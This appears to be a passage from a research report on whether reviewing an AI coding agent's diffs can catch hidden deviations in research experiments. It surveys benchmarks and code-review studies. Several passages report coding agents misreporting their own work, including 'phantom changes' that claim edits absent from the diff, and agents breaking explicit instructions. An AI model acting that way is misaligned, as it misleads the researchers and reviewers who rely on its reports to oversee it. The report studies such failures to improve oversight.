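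Casserini and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the 'Diff'*, call the general problem "agentic entropy", a gradual drift in which an agent's changes are each correct locally but weaken the overall design. In their example, a web application's rules require all database queries to go through one dedicated module. A user asks for a cache to speed up the product catalogue, and the agent writes a query that bypasses the module. The code passes its tests and the site gets faster. The diff shows a new import and a query, which look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

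The example is less of a problem for diffs than Casserini and colleagues suggest. The forbidden query appears in the changed lines, and a reviewer who knew the rule could reject it, but the diff doesn't show the rule. They also worry that as people delegate more work, they gradually lose the knowledge of the system they need to spot such a violation. This is plausible, but the paper proposes a framework and doesn't measure how often drift happens or how many cases reviewers miss.

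*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tracks repetitive code and the concentration of complicated logic in a few functions as agents repeatedly extend their own code. It finds that agents tend to add new logic to existing functions instead of writing separate ones, which test results alone don't reveal. Messy code doesn't necessarily mean the experiment is wrong, but it makes the next diff harder to judge, because a short edit inside a large, tangled function can have effects far from the lines shown.

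Unlike the other hidden deviations, drift can be exposed by a diff between the first and last versions, which would show all the discarded data at once. But 100 small diffs may add up to one so long that nobody wants to read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing a whole contribution, defined by its purpose and effect, which may include hundreds of separate changes.

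### When the baseline departs from its own paper

Checking that a codebase reproduces its paper's results, as the *RExBench* experts did, is a good test of premise 1, but it can't rule out a mismatch between the paper's description and the code. The published numbers normally come from the code, so code that deviates from the description can still reproduce them.

*SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych's collection of such mismatches, includes an example. A paper describes a layer that adjusts its values f by computing σ∘f + μ, where two small networks produce the scale σ and the shift μ. The code first passes both through a sigmoid, a function whose output lies between 0 and 1, so the layer can only shrink values and shift them upwards. If an agent reuses this layer in a new experiment, the diff shows only the layer's name. A comparison with the old model may still be fair, but the researcher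 would wrongly believe they were comparing against the paper's method.

To find real cases, Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 GitHub issues from 1,890 repositories linked to papers, used a small language model to pick out 232 candidates, and kept 59 after checking by hand. They also used GPT-5 to extract 132 candidates from 171 reports on attempts to reproduce papers, and kept 65. A further check of each case against the paper and the code left 92 discrepancies from 72 papers. To get a larger and more varied set, they had GPT-5 create another 543 by altering the code of 204 other projects.

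The discrepancies fall into three types. In a difference, the code does something different from what the paper describes, as in the sigmoid example; these make up 55% of the real cases. In a code omission, the code lacks a step that the paper describes. In a paper omission, the code contains an important component that the paper never mentions. Paper omissions account for half of the cases from reproduction reports, and they matter particularly for agents, because an agent that extends the old code will keep a component that the researcher may not know exists.

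Baumgärtner and Gurevych then gave 22 language models each paper together with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. GPT-5 found 70% of the artificial ones, but it had an advantage because it had created them. The models found code omissions most easily and paper omissions least easily. Readers can check the code for each step the paper describes, but they have no similar guide to which undescribed code is important. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates probably understate what is now possible.

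When Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave the top models only the code, without the paper, the share of real discrepancies the models found fell by an average of 19.2 percentage points, or nearly half. A reviewer who reads a diff without going back to the paper lacks the same information and also sees far less of the code.

The study also suggests that a paper with one known mismatch usually has others. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the additional discrepancies that three models had reported. Including those already in the collection but leaving out minor ones, they counted 129 discrepancies, or more than six per paper. The papers weren't a random sample, but the count is high enough that an auditor shouldn't assume a published baseline matches its description.

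### Clues in the diff and where they run out

A defender of auditing by diff can reply that a good reviewer also reads code outside the diff. Many hidden deviations leave a clue in the changed lines, such as a call to an unchanged function, a setting without a value or a file path. A reviewer who follows these clues into the rest of the repository still has much less to read than someone without a diff. In the point-cloud example, a reviewer who opened the loss function would find the smoothing within a minute.

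This is a fair reply for some deviations but not for others:

| Where the deviation is | Possible clue in the diff | Why the clue may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A call that leaves options unset | The call is in unchanged code |
| Configuration file | The name of a setting | The diff shows the requested value, so nothing looks wrong |
| Data split | A variable that holds the data | Its name suggests the right part of the data |
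| Evaluation script | A call to the script | The agent ran it from the terminal |
| Command, environment or cache | An option or file location | The diff doesn't show the command or the file's contents |
| Missing edit | A similar edit elsewhere | Nothing marks the place that the agent overlooked |
| Information the agent read | A suspiciously specific value | The agent used it only to choose between ordinary options |
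| Drift | A small change of a familiar kind | The earlier changes are in other diffs |

Even when a diff contains a clue, it may lead the reviewer to the wrong code. The names in a diff lead to code that the new lines use, but in the checkpoint example the fault is in the training loop, which calls the loss function and isn't mentioned in it. To find the loop, the reviewer has to search the repository for everything that calls the function, then for everything that uses the result. This may take a few minutes in a small program. In a large one, the CACE principle means that almost any setting or piece of data could affect the score, so the reviewer would have to read most of the program to follow every connection.

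Variable names in a diff can mislead a reviewer. Suppose the diff contains the line `score = evaluate(model, val_data)`, and an unchanged file loads the test set into `val_data`, as might happen in a codebase that never had a validation split. The line evaluates the model on test data, but it appears to use validation data, which is what most researchers would want at that point. A reviewer would discover the error only by checking where `val_data` is defined, and the name gives no reason to check.

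## How often agents misread code they leave unchanged

An agent can miss an inherited setting because it never opened the file containing it, or because it misunderstood what it read. No published study appears to measure separately how often agents misread defaults or data splits in research code they edit. The closest evidence comes from studies of which files agents open, how often their code runs but gives a wrong answer, and whether they follow requirements that appear only in a project's existing files.

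### What agents open before they edit

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the benchmark of unrequested actions, also checks whether agents open the files they need. It takes functions from 115 GitHub repositories, along with an existing record of the other code each function uses. In the coding tasks, the body of a function is deleted and an agent has to write it again from its description. The required files are those that contain the code the original function used. For tasks that move a function, they also include the files that refer to it.

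After each run, a language model compares the agent's log with the list of required files. On a sample of 200 logs, its results matched those of human annotators 96.5% of the time. Agents failed this check in 21.67–33.33% of code-generation cases, in up to 67.50% of file-management cases (deleting files and moving functions), and in up to 98.50% of system-interaction cases (running or testing a function).

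The first range averages over three kinds of coding task with very different results. Two of the three need only the file that contains the function. In the three frameworks with detailed results (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), no agent failed the check on those tasks. On the third kind, which needs code from other files, agents failed in 65–100% of cases. Research code is mostly like the third kind, since a new loss or model relies on a training loop, settings and data loading that are usually in other files.

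However, an agent fails the check if it skips a required file or opens one that isn't on the list, so an agent that reads the whole repository also fails. The designers inspected runs by hand and concluded that agents tend to act before looking around, but they don't report how many failures were of each kind. The 65–100% is therefore an upper limit on how often these agents skipped a required file.

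The check also can't show whether an agent understood what it read. In one task, the designers moved a file from one repository into another, where its imports no longer worked, and asked agents to find and remove it. GPT-5 in smolagents failed the reading check in 2% of cases, but in 92% it deleted something it should have kept. It had opened the right files and presumably misjudged them.

Skipping a required file doesn't always cause an error, either. One agent had to move a function in sumy, a text summarisation library, without breaking the code that used it. It opened only two of the five required files, missing two modules and a test file, but it also updated the import in the file where the function used to be. If that import lets other code import the function from its old location, the three unread files still work. An agent may also correctly guess what a function does from its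 name.

A test of the finished code can't distinguish a lucky guess from careful reading, and it will miss a wrong guess that affects only inputs it doesn't cover. The table shows how often agents failed the reading check on coding tasks that needed other files, and how often the judge model marked the task as not done.

| Framework and model | Failed the reading check | Task not done |
|---|---|---|
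| smolagents, GPT-5 | 65% | 14% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| smolagents, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 98.5% | 0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 70% | 4.5% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 26% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 70.5% | 8.5% |

The second column of figures is less reliable than the first, because the judge worked from logs and agreed with human annotators on this question only 72% of the time. Still, most of these agents seem to have finished tasks without reading the dependencies as expected. But the 98.50% figure for system interaction comes from Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also failed 97.5% of those tasks, so a user would have noticed that something was wrong.

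This evidence is only indirectly relevant to experiments, because the repositories contain general Python software and the tasks involve no training runs, data splits or scores. It shows that agents often write code without reading the dependencies they were expected to read, but not how often this makes a result wrong.

The reading check accepts even a keyword search within a file, so an agent could pass it without seeing the line that matters, such as a default value set near the top. *SWE-Explore* (2026) is a benchmark that evaluates agents at the level of individual lines. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, an agent receives a bug report and a software project and must return a ranked list of the relevant code. The reference answer consists mainly of lines that agents read while successfully repairing the same bug. The benchmark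 covers 848 problems from 203 projects.

General coding agents usually found the right file but listed only 14–19% of the relevant lines. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed a repair model only some of the relevant lines. On the easier problems, most repairs failed when the model saw less than half of those lines, and the success rate rose sharply as the share shown increased from 50% to 75%. Extra irrelevant code did little harm, so missing relevant code hurts an agent more than reading extra code.

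The coverage of under 20% may overstate how much relevant code agents miss in ordinary work. A list of recommended passages may leave out code that the agent would read while making a repair, and the reference used to measure coverage comes from agents that found enough to succeed. The repair experiment concerns missing information that makes a fix fail, which a test can catch. But if an agent finds the file with the loss function and misses the default that smooths the labels, training will still run and produce a score.

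### Code that runs but gives wrong answers

Fewer studies check an agent's understanding of existing code against a numerical result. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reproduction to Replication* with a benchmark called AutoExperiment. They removed one or more functions from the code of four machine learning papers, choosing from 85 functions. The agent received the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper without its numerical results. It had to write the missing functions and get within 5% of the original code's results.

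With one function missing, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 36.5% of the time. With two missing, the best rate was 9.6%, and with five missing, most models were close to zero. Much of this drop would occur even if agents understood a codebase with several gaps as well as one with a single gap. An agent that gets each function right 36.5% of the time, independently of the others, will get two right 0.365² ≈ 13% of the time and five right less than 1% of the time. The measured 9.6% is only a little lower than 13%, so the extra gaps may have made each function slightly harder.

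When one function was missing from the code, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded 35.3% of the time with the paper and 34.1% without it. Kim and colleagues found that the remaining functions often contained enough information to infer the missing one. When four functions were missing, agents without the paper failed completely. Kim and colleagues also noticed that agents often copied the style of the surrounding code more than they followed the paper.

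So these agents did use the code around the gap, and may have relied on it too much. Relying on it is harmless when the aim is to restore the original experiment. But when a researcher asks for a change, an agent that imitates the surrounding code may keep a convention that the new method should drop.

AutoExperiment also shows how debugging can turn a crash into a silent error. About 69% of first attempts crashed. Agents got 29.1% of runs working, but only 18.6% ended with correct code. More than a third of the repaired runs therefore finished with wrong numbers.

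The task is close to editing research code, but the benchmark fixes the parts of the experiment where misread settings would do the most harm. The command, data and rest of the code come from the original study. An agent that fills in a function has little opportunity to choose the wrong split or forget to override a default, so the failure rates don't measure how often agents make those mistakes. The models tested are also old.

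*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) comes closer to the problem of a wrong setting. Necula asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write programs that answer questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. One task was to find the gap between female and male unemployment. Eurostat's datasets label categories such as age groups and units with short codes. A program that uses the wrong category code can still run and return a plausible number, for example one based on the total population instead of the labour force.

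In condition A, the model received the question, the name of the dataset and the required output format. Condition B added a metadata card, which described the dataset's dimensions and listed the relevant codes and the meanings of its units. The model attempted 30 tasks three times in each condition:

| Outcome of 90 runs | A: no metadata card | B: with metadata card |
|---|---|---|
| Program ran with valid output | 71 | 69 |
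| Exactly correct | 25 | 46 |
| Silent error | 46 (64.8% of those that ran) | 23 (33.3%) |
| Wrong filters | 39 | 4 |
| Wrong shape of result | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong unit | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong values | 1 | 2 |

A filter selects part of a dataset, such as one country or age group. The card nearly eliminated wrong filters, so most of the silent errors in condition A came from missing facts about the data. The card may not have caused the increase in wrong units, because Necula counted each failed run only under the first kind of error found. A wrong filter in condition A could therefore keep a wrong unit in the same answer from being counted.

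Condition A doesn't strictly measure misreading, because the model couldn't look up the codes before writing its program and had to guess or remember them. An agent in a codebase can normally look up a default or see where a variable gets its data, and the study suggests what may happen if it doesn't check. Having the facts isn't enough, though, since a third of the programs that ran in condition B were still silently wrong.

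Running the program and trying again helped, but error messages made no measurable difference. In condition C, the model could make up to two repairs using messages about crashes and invalid output. In condition D, it had the same number of attempts but received only the original request again after a failure. Both conditions produced 69 correct answers out of 90, and more than a fifth of the programs that ran still gave wrong answers without raising an error. A crash report can help locate a faulty line, but it can't show that the program used the wrong population.

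In Necula's first version of the experiment, some correct answers were also marked wrong because the instructions didn't fully specify the format the scoring program required. Each entry in a ranking had to use the label "code", but the instructions didn't mention this, and the model reasonably used "geo" for countries. The instructions were also unclear about how to write the units. After the instructions specified both, the success rate in condition C rose from 53.3% to 76.7%. When Necula instead rescored the original answers with a more tolerant rule for rankings, the rate was 74.4%, so nearly half of the apparent errors were correct statistics in an unexpected format.

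An unchanged evaluation script in a research repository can cause the same problem, although an agent there could open the script and check it. The programs in Necula's study were all new, so it provides no misreading rate for edited code.

### Requirements that appear only in the project

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 75 requests from researchers' own projects to test whether agents follow the parts of the intended method that are found in earlier decisions and existing files rather than in the request. The agent received the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still applied, and the project as it stood at the time, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. A judge model then checked the agent's work against a checklist, and the agent succeeded only if it passed every item.

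For three models, Lin and colleagues compared a narrow check with a wider one. The narrow check covered what the request asked for and general professional standards. All three models passed it in about 69% of runs. The wider check added requirements from earlier decisions and project files, and success fell sharply:

| Model | Narrow check | With project requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
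| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

Depending on the model, between 42% and 59% of the runs that passed the narrow check broke at least one project requirement. A reviewer who compares a diff only with the wording of the request could easily miss these violations. The fall in the score doesn't prove that agents find project requirements especially hard, because adding any requirement can only lower a score that demands a perfect checklist.

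One task shows how this can happen in a training run. A researcher was reproducing CylindFormer, a method that matches photographs to a 3D scene to work out the camera's position. Part of the loss was stuck at zero, and the agent had to repair the training while keeping to the paper's method. In two runs, the agent got the model training again. One run passed all 20 checks, while the other failed four, all of which concerned the method.

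Among other faults, the second run's loss used squared distances but kept the margins set for ordinary distances. These margins are the thresholds that determine when a pair of features counts as close enough or far enough apart. A margin of 0.1, for example, would now correspond to a distance of √0.1, or about 0.32, instead of 0.1. The new formula could look sensible in a diff, and a reviewer would need to know the old margins and the paper to see the mismatch. Lin and colleagues say the run "introduces or retains" its four deviations, and any retained from the existing code wouldn't appear in the diff. They don't measure whether these faults made the trained model less accurate.

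Names in the project could also mislead. A DeepSeek run on the same task delivered a component named after KPConv, a method that combines information from neighbouring points, but the component processed each point separately. In another project, a DeepSeek run made several datasets share one index directory, although each needed its own index. This resembles a configuration error, since the search code can be right while the stored data it uses is wrong.

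*ARE-bench* is more relevant to real research than the other benchmarks, but it doesn't give a rate for misread settings or splits. Some of its checks do cover them. For example, the CylindFormer checklist required the agent to keep the official data split and not use test performance to choose a model, and both runs passed. But Lin and colleagues report results only for broad stages of research. The average success rate was 86% for data and environment work, which includes installing software as well as creating splits, and 57% for running experiments, which includes diagnosing failures as well as configuring runs. Many tasks also don't involve editing code.

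Records of everyday coding show which misreadings developers notice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. A language model identified episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and a second pass discarded poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human annotators judged about 93% of a sample to be genuine.

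The closest category to misreading existing code is wrong project diagnosis, in which the agent misunderstood the codebase or how the system behaved. It occurred in 11.56% of episodes. For example, some agents blamed a stale cache for a build failure that came from a particular file. The leading cause of such misdiagnoses was acting before gathering enough information about the project, which accounted for 11.11% of all episodes. The most common problem overall was that agents broke an explicit instruction, in 38% of episodes. They misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported their own work in 23%. These shares overlap because an episode could have more than one label.

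Of the 1,372 episodes in Tang and colleagues' results that damaged the system or project, about 29 (2.11%) affected the environment or configuration. Because this figure is based on where damage occurred, it doesn't include cases where an agent misread a setting and left it unchanged. Their category "default-driven override" refers to an agent following its own habits against the developer's wishes, not to default values in code.

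The method is also poorly suited to finding silent errors, because it counts only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned in the session. If nobody checks a data split, for example, an error in it won't be counted. In the episodes with a visible resolution, 91% of the corrections came after the developer objected, and only 3% came from the agent unprompted. The small number of configuration cases is therefore not evidence that misread settings are rare in research.

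### Whether newer models read more

A supporter of auditing by diff could reply that these failures belong to older models and that newer ones read more before they edit. Results have improved. Tang and colleagues found that problems became less frequent per developer message between February 2025 and April 2026, and that wrong project diagnoses made up a shrinking share of them. In *ARE-bench*, which tested the newest models of any of these studies, GPT-6.1-Sol passed every check in 66.2% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, while the other five models each did so in less than 40%.

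About a third of GPT-6.1-Sol's runs still failed at least one check. Of those 76 runs, 65 contained an error rather than only an omission, and 47 failed only one or two checks. Reviewers would probably find these near misses harder to notice than work that is wrong throughout. Lin and colleagues don't publish the comparison between narrow and wider checks for GPT-6.1-Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so it isn't clear how many of these failures came from misunderstanding the project. The two models also ran in different agent frameworks, which may account for part of the difference between them.

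A model that gets better results doesn't necessarily read more. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Claude Code framework failed the reading check in 23% of code-generation cases, about as often as GPT-5 in the other frameworks, but failed to do the task in only 1%. It may have read less than required and guessed well, or failed the check because it read more than required. The Decoder reports that all six models tested in one agent on *SWE-Explore* found files more reliably than lines, though the GPT models did best.

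Telling agents to read more has had mixed results. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* gave agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash rules that included inspecting relevant files before making changes. Failures on the reading check fell from 52% to 39% in smolagents but only from 60% to 56% in OpenHands. When agents also had tools suited to each task, the rates fell to 21% in smolagents and 44% in OpenHands. One tool listed the local files that a given file imports, but not the files that those import. The paper suggests that some agents treated this list as complete, in which case they could still miss a default value set two files away.

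The latest models probably misread existing code less often, but these studies can't show by how much. Researchers could measure this by putting an unusual default or a mislabelled data split in the unchanged part of a research codebase, asking agents for an edit that depends on it, and recording what the agents read and which experiment they ran.

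## What human reviewers find when they read a change

The person who reads an agent's diff may be the last one able to notice that the agent misunderstood the code it was extending. Premise 3 of the argument for auditing by diff is that this person can recognise a deviation in the changed lines, and premise 4 is that someone reads those lines. Software researchers have plenty of evidence on both premises, but nearly all of it concerns ordinary defects rather than departures from a research method.

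### Two figures on what review lets through

Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) found in *Investigating Code Review Quality* that 54% of the reviewed changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, introduced bugs. They filtered 44,595 commits (saved changes) from January 2013 to January 2014 down to 27,270, linked these to Mozilla's bug tracker, and used an algorithm called SZZ to work out which had caused bugs. SZZ takes the lines that a bug-fixing commit altered and finds the earlier commit that last touched them.

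The 54% is therefore the share of approved changes that SZZ identified as the source of a later bug. It isn't the share of bugs that reviewers missed, because it leaves out the bugs they caught before approval. SZZ can also identify the wrong commit, for instance when a fix also tidies harmless lines nearby. Researchers who later used a version of SZZ on another project checked its output by hand and removed unrelated commits.

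*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. This figure doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers found. A reviewer who found the only bug in a change but also made nine comments about naming would score 10%, while one who found one bug out of five and made no other comments would score 100%.

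So neither figure measures the chance that a reviewer recognises a visible fault (q in the earlier calculation). To measure q, researchers have to know how many faults there were to find.

### An experiment with planted defects

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, planted the faults themselves. They wanted to know whether reviewers do better when a change that mixes two purposes is split in two. Their 28 participants were 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. Each first added three small features to a computer game of about 3,000 lines, to get to know the code.

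The participants then reviewed a change of around 100 lines in seven files. It gave one of the game's enemies a new way of moving and reorganised a method that all the enemies shared. Half the participants received everything in one pull request (a proposed change, displayed as a diff), and half received a separate pull request for each purpose. Both groups could open the rest of the code in a browser. The change contained three functional defects, so each group of 14 had 42 chances to find a defect.

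| | One mixed change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s |

In total, the participants found 37 of a possible 84 defects, or 44%. They were reviewing a short diff to a small program, had recently practised with the code, and had been told to check that the change worked. Reviewers of an agent's research code will often have none of these advantages.

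Splitting the change didn't help people find more defects. Of the differences in the table, only the one in false alarms was statistically significant, and it rests on seven comments, which one researcher classified. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a real effect on the number of defects found.

The false alarms may have fallen because people who received separate changes more often looked up the code that the changed lines used or affected, as screen recordings showed. By di Biase and colleagues' counts, this group looked at such code before finding 13 of its 17 defects, compared with 12 of 20 in the group with the mixed change. Three of the six false alarms in the mixed-change group came from people who went straight from considering the purpose of the change to judging whether it was correct. One participant objected that only one class used a certain method,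 although other classes used it too.

This is a modest reason for someone auditing an experiment to ask the agent to keep code cleanup separate from changes to the method, because finding hidden deviations requires this kind of search outside the diff. But the participants who searched more didn't find more of the planted defects, so any benefit for finding deviations is a guess.

Slower kinds of review can do better than 44%. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) describes the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. A small team with assigned roles prepared for a meeting, went through the code with written checklists, and approved it only after someone had verified the corrections. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing, and up to 80% in some cases. Software teams later switched to quicker reviews, largely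 because inspections were rigid and slow. A researcher could still inspect one important experiment this way, but could hardly inspect 100 a night.

### The security defects that reviewers missed

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared the defects that reviewers caught with those they let through in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. From 404,878 code reviews, they collected 516 in which a reviewer caught a security defect. They also found 374 in which reviewers approved a change that introduced one. The two sets come from different searches, so their sizes don't give a detection rate, but they contain strikingly different kinds of defect:

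| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to shut down or release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty coordination of parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Missing or faulty check of input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines, such as a call to `strcpy`, a function that copies text without checking that it fits. They tend to miss defects that require running the code or understanding a larger part of the program. The two rows about releasing resources show the difference. A reviewer can often see within one function that the code never releases a resource. But to see that the code uses a resource after it has been released, the reviewer has to know about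 everything that might have released it.

The table probably exaggerates the contrast. Paul and colleagues identified the defects reviewers caught by searching their comments for 105 keywords, including "strcpy", "race" and "deadlock", a method more likely to find defects with distinctive names. They took the defects reviewers missed from the project's bug tracker. If a reviewer overlooked a dangerous function and nobody reported it as a security bug, the table omits it.

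Paul and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find out what else distinguished the two sets of reviews. The best predictor was the number of directories a change touched. Reviewers were more likely to miss the defect when a change touched more directories. The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers already expected problems. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

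Reviewers caught more defects in longer reviews, but this is weak evidence that reading slowly helps. Paul and colleagues measured the time from the start of a review to its end, including any waiting. Finding a defect could also have prolonged a review, since the author then had to correct the code.

### Why reviewers need code the diff doesn't show

The difficulty with larger contexts fits what reviewers report. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013), developers at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but they found understanding the change hardest. A reviewer has to work out what the code did before, what it does now and which other parts of the program depend on it, and a diff provides only some of this information.

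Pascarella and colleagues (2018) broke the problem down further in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*. As Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, summarise it, they examined 900 discussions between reviewers and authors and identified seven things that reviewers want to know:

- whether another solution would be better
- whether they have understood the change correctly
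- why the author made it
- how the surrounding code works
- whether the change is necessary
- whether it needs someone with special expertise
- whether the author should split it

In the penalty example from the start of the report, a reviewer can tell from the added line what the program computes, but not why the researcher wanted the penalty, whether another part of the code already applies one, or whether a penalty of this kind suits the model. Reviewers get many such answers from human authors by asking. They can ask an agent too, but Estes and colleagues warn that agents sometimes make things up, so the answer also has to be checked. They propose giving reviewers short extracts from the trajectory instead.

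Estes and colleagues add four needs that recur in studies of AI-written code. One is completeness, or whether the change includes everything it should. Reviewers can't tell this from the changed lines, as the early-stopping example showed.

Reviewers who know the codebase can supply some of what the diff leaves out. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers who had done a large share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a defect in it. Doing many reviews overall did not help, and the busiest reviewers did slightly worse. Paul and colleagues suggest they may have been tired or had less time for each review. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, cites an analysis of more than 100,000 reviews in open-source projects, which also found that expertise in the relevant part of a system was a good indicator of review quality.

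Familiarity with the code helps reviewers catch misleading names, such as `val_data` for a variable that holds the test set. Someone who wrote the data loading code would probably question that name, but someone who downloaded the repository last week to test an idea would have no reason to, even if they had read many diffs in other projects.

### From software defects to departures from a method

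These results apply to some deviations more than others. Some deviations are ordinary bugs, such as the code in *RExBench* that misread a library's output and used 0.0 instead. A reviewer can find such a bug by following the program's logic, so the evidence on ordinary defects is a reasonable guide here.

Other deviations are code that works correctly but implements the wrong experiment, like the loss function that smooths the labels. Participants in the di Biase experiment could judge the planted defects by how the game ought to behave. An auditor has to check the code against an instruction, a paper and a set of conventions, so people probably recognise fewer deviations of this kind than ordinary defects.

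The Chromium OS results are a closer parallel because they show where reviewers fail to look. Forgetting to override a default is like forgetting to check an input, since in both cases the fault is missing code. Loading the wrong data split is like faulty access control, because whether a line is right depends on what other code has set up. If the parallel holds, reviewers will catch a wrong sign in a formula far more often than a test set with a misleading name. No one seems to have tested this on research code.

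A researcher who audits an agent's work has one advantage over most code reviewers. They wrote the request, so they already know why the change exists, while other reviewers have to work it out. A colleague could get part of the same benefit from seeing the instruction next to the diff. Estes and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people reviewing code labelled as AI-generated used the prompt as a statement of requirements.

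Researchers are less able than software developers to learn from the errors they miss in review. Mozilla's developers eventually found the bugs in the changes they had approved, so Kononenko and colleagues could count them. A silent error in an experiment may never be found, so nobody can count such misses from a bug tracker.

### How people say they review agents' work

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked how they review an agent's code, 56% said they inspect diffs, 63% said they compare the output with the requirements, and 38% said they rely on automated tests. Respondents could choose several methods. The 44% who didn't choose diffs may still read the code in some other form.

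Of the respondents, 55% found large changes or changes to several files hard to read, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looks plausible. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

The survey also covered agents' actions other than writing code, such as running commands or connecting to outside services. Only 20% of the developers log or audit these actions. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without looking closely. The figure was nearly as high, at 61%, among the 105 respondents who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code.

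For an experiment, this means that someone may approve, with little thought, the command that runs the program on a tenth of the data, and then study every changed line. However, developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without much scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Quick approval can be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless.

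All of these findings are self-reported, mostly by software developers rather than researchers. Wu and colleagues also rejected almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions they received, many because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

In another survey, developers said they are stricter with AI than with colleagues. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 19.4% would block a human's change and 43.9% would block an AI's. About 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code.

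Reviewers may be less strict than they say. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no detectable effect on their decisions, but making the code more complex led them to accept more of the incorrect revisions. A complicated diff may exhaust reviewers' ability to find a reason to object, when it should make them more cautious.

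### What reviewers write about agents' code

Review comments show what people do in practice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) uses 278,790 conversations about specific changed lines in 300 open-source projects. This total is less informative about human auditors than it sounds, because AI reviewers started more than half of the conversations and only 6,519 (2.3%) began with a person commenting on an agent's code. Zhong and colleagues compared these 6,519 with 116,874 that began with a person commenting on human-written code.

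Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer, averaging roughly 1.97 comments instead of 1.76. This could mean people examined the code more closely, but some of the extra comments had little to do with it. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to create a second pull request, and the reviewer gradually discovered that it couldn't.

The opening comments also differed. With human-written code, 31% sought to understand the change, for instance by asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% with agents' code. Reviewers of agents' code more often suggested an edit without asking a question or naming a weakness (32.6% of cases, compared with 11.7% for human-written code).

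If reviewers of experiments behave the same way, they are giving up one of the better ways to find deviations. Asking why a training loop saves the checkpoint with the best test score could expose a problem that no suggested edit would. Zhong and colleagues' data can't show why the drop occurred. Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent for its reasons, or agents may have received simpler tasks.

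The comparison has two further weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues identified authors by their accounts, so an agent's code counts as human-written if a person submitted it from their own account. Their data also includes only comments, so it can't show how often a reviewer read a faulty line and wrote nothing.

Reviewers also rely on the description that comes with a change, and agents' descriptions are sometimes false. Estes and colleagues cite a study by Gong and colleagues of 23,247 pull requests by coding agents. The most common mismatch between description and code was a "phantom change", where the description claims work that isn't in the diff. This doesn't show how common phantom changes are among all pull requests. Projects accepted pull requests with serious mismatches far less often, perhaps because reviewers noticed the false claims or because the work was poor in other ways.

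Reading the diff helps reviewers catch phantom changes, which are edits an agent reports but didn't make. If an agent reports that it removed early stopping and the diff contains no such edit, a reviewer can catch the false claim, which they couldn't do from the summary alone. The diff doesn't help catch false claims about the run itself, such as that the model trained on all the data.

### Whether anyone reads the change

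Premise 4 often fails for agents' code in general. Estes and colleagues cite one study that found most agent-written pull requests receive no review, and another that found about 80% of the changes people co-wrote with AI in code they didn't own were merged without explicit review.

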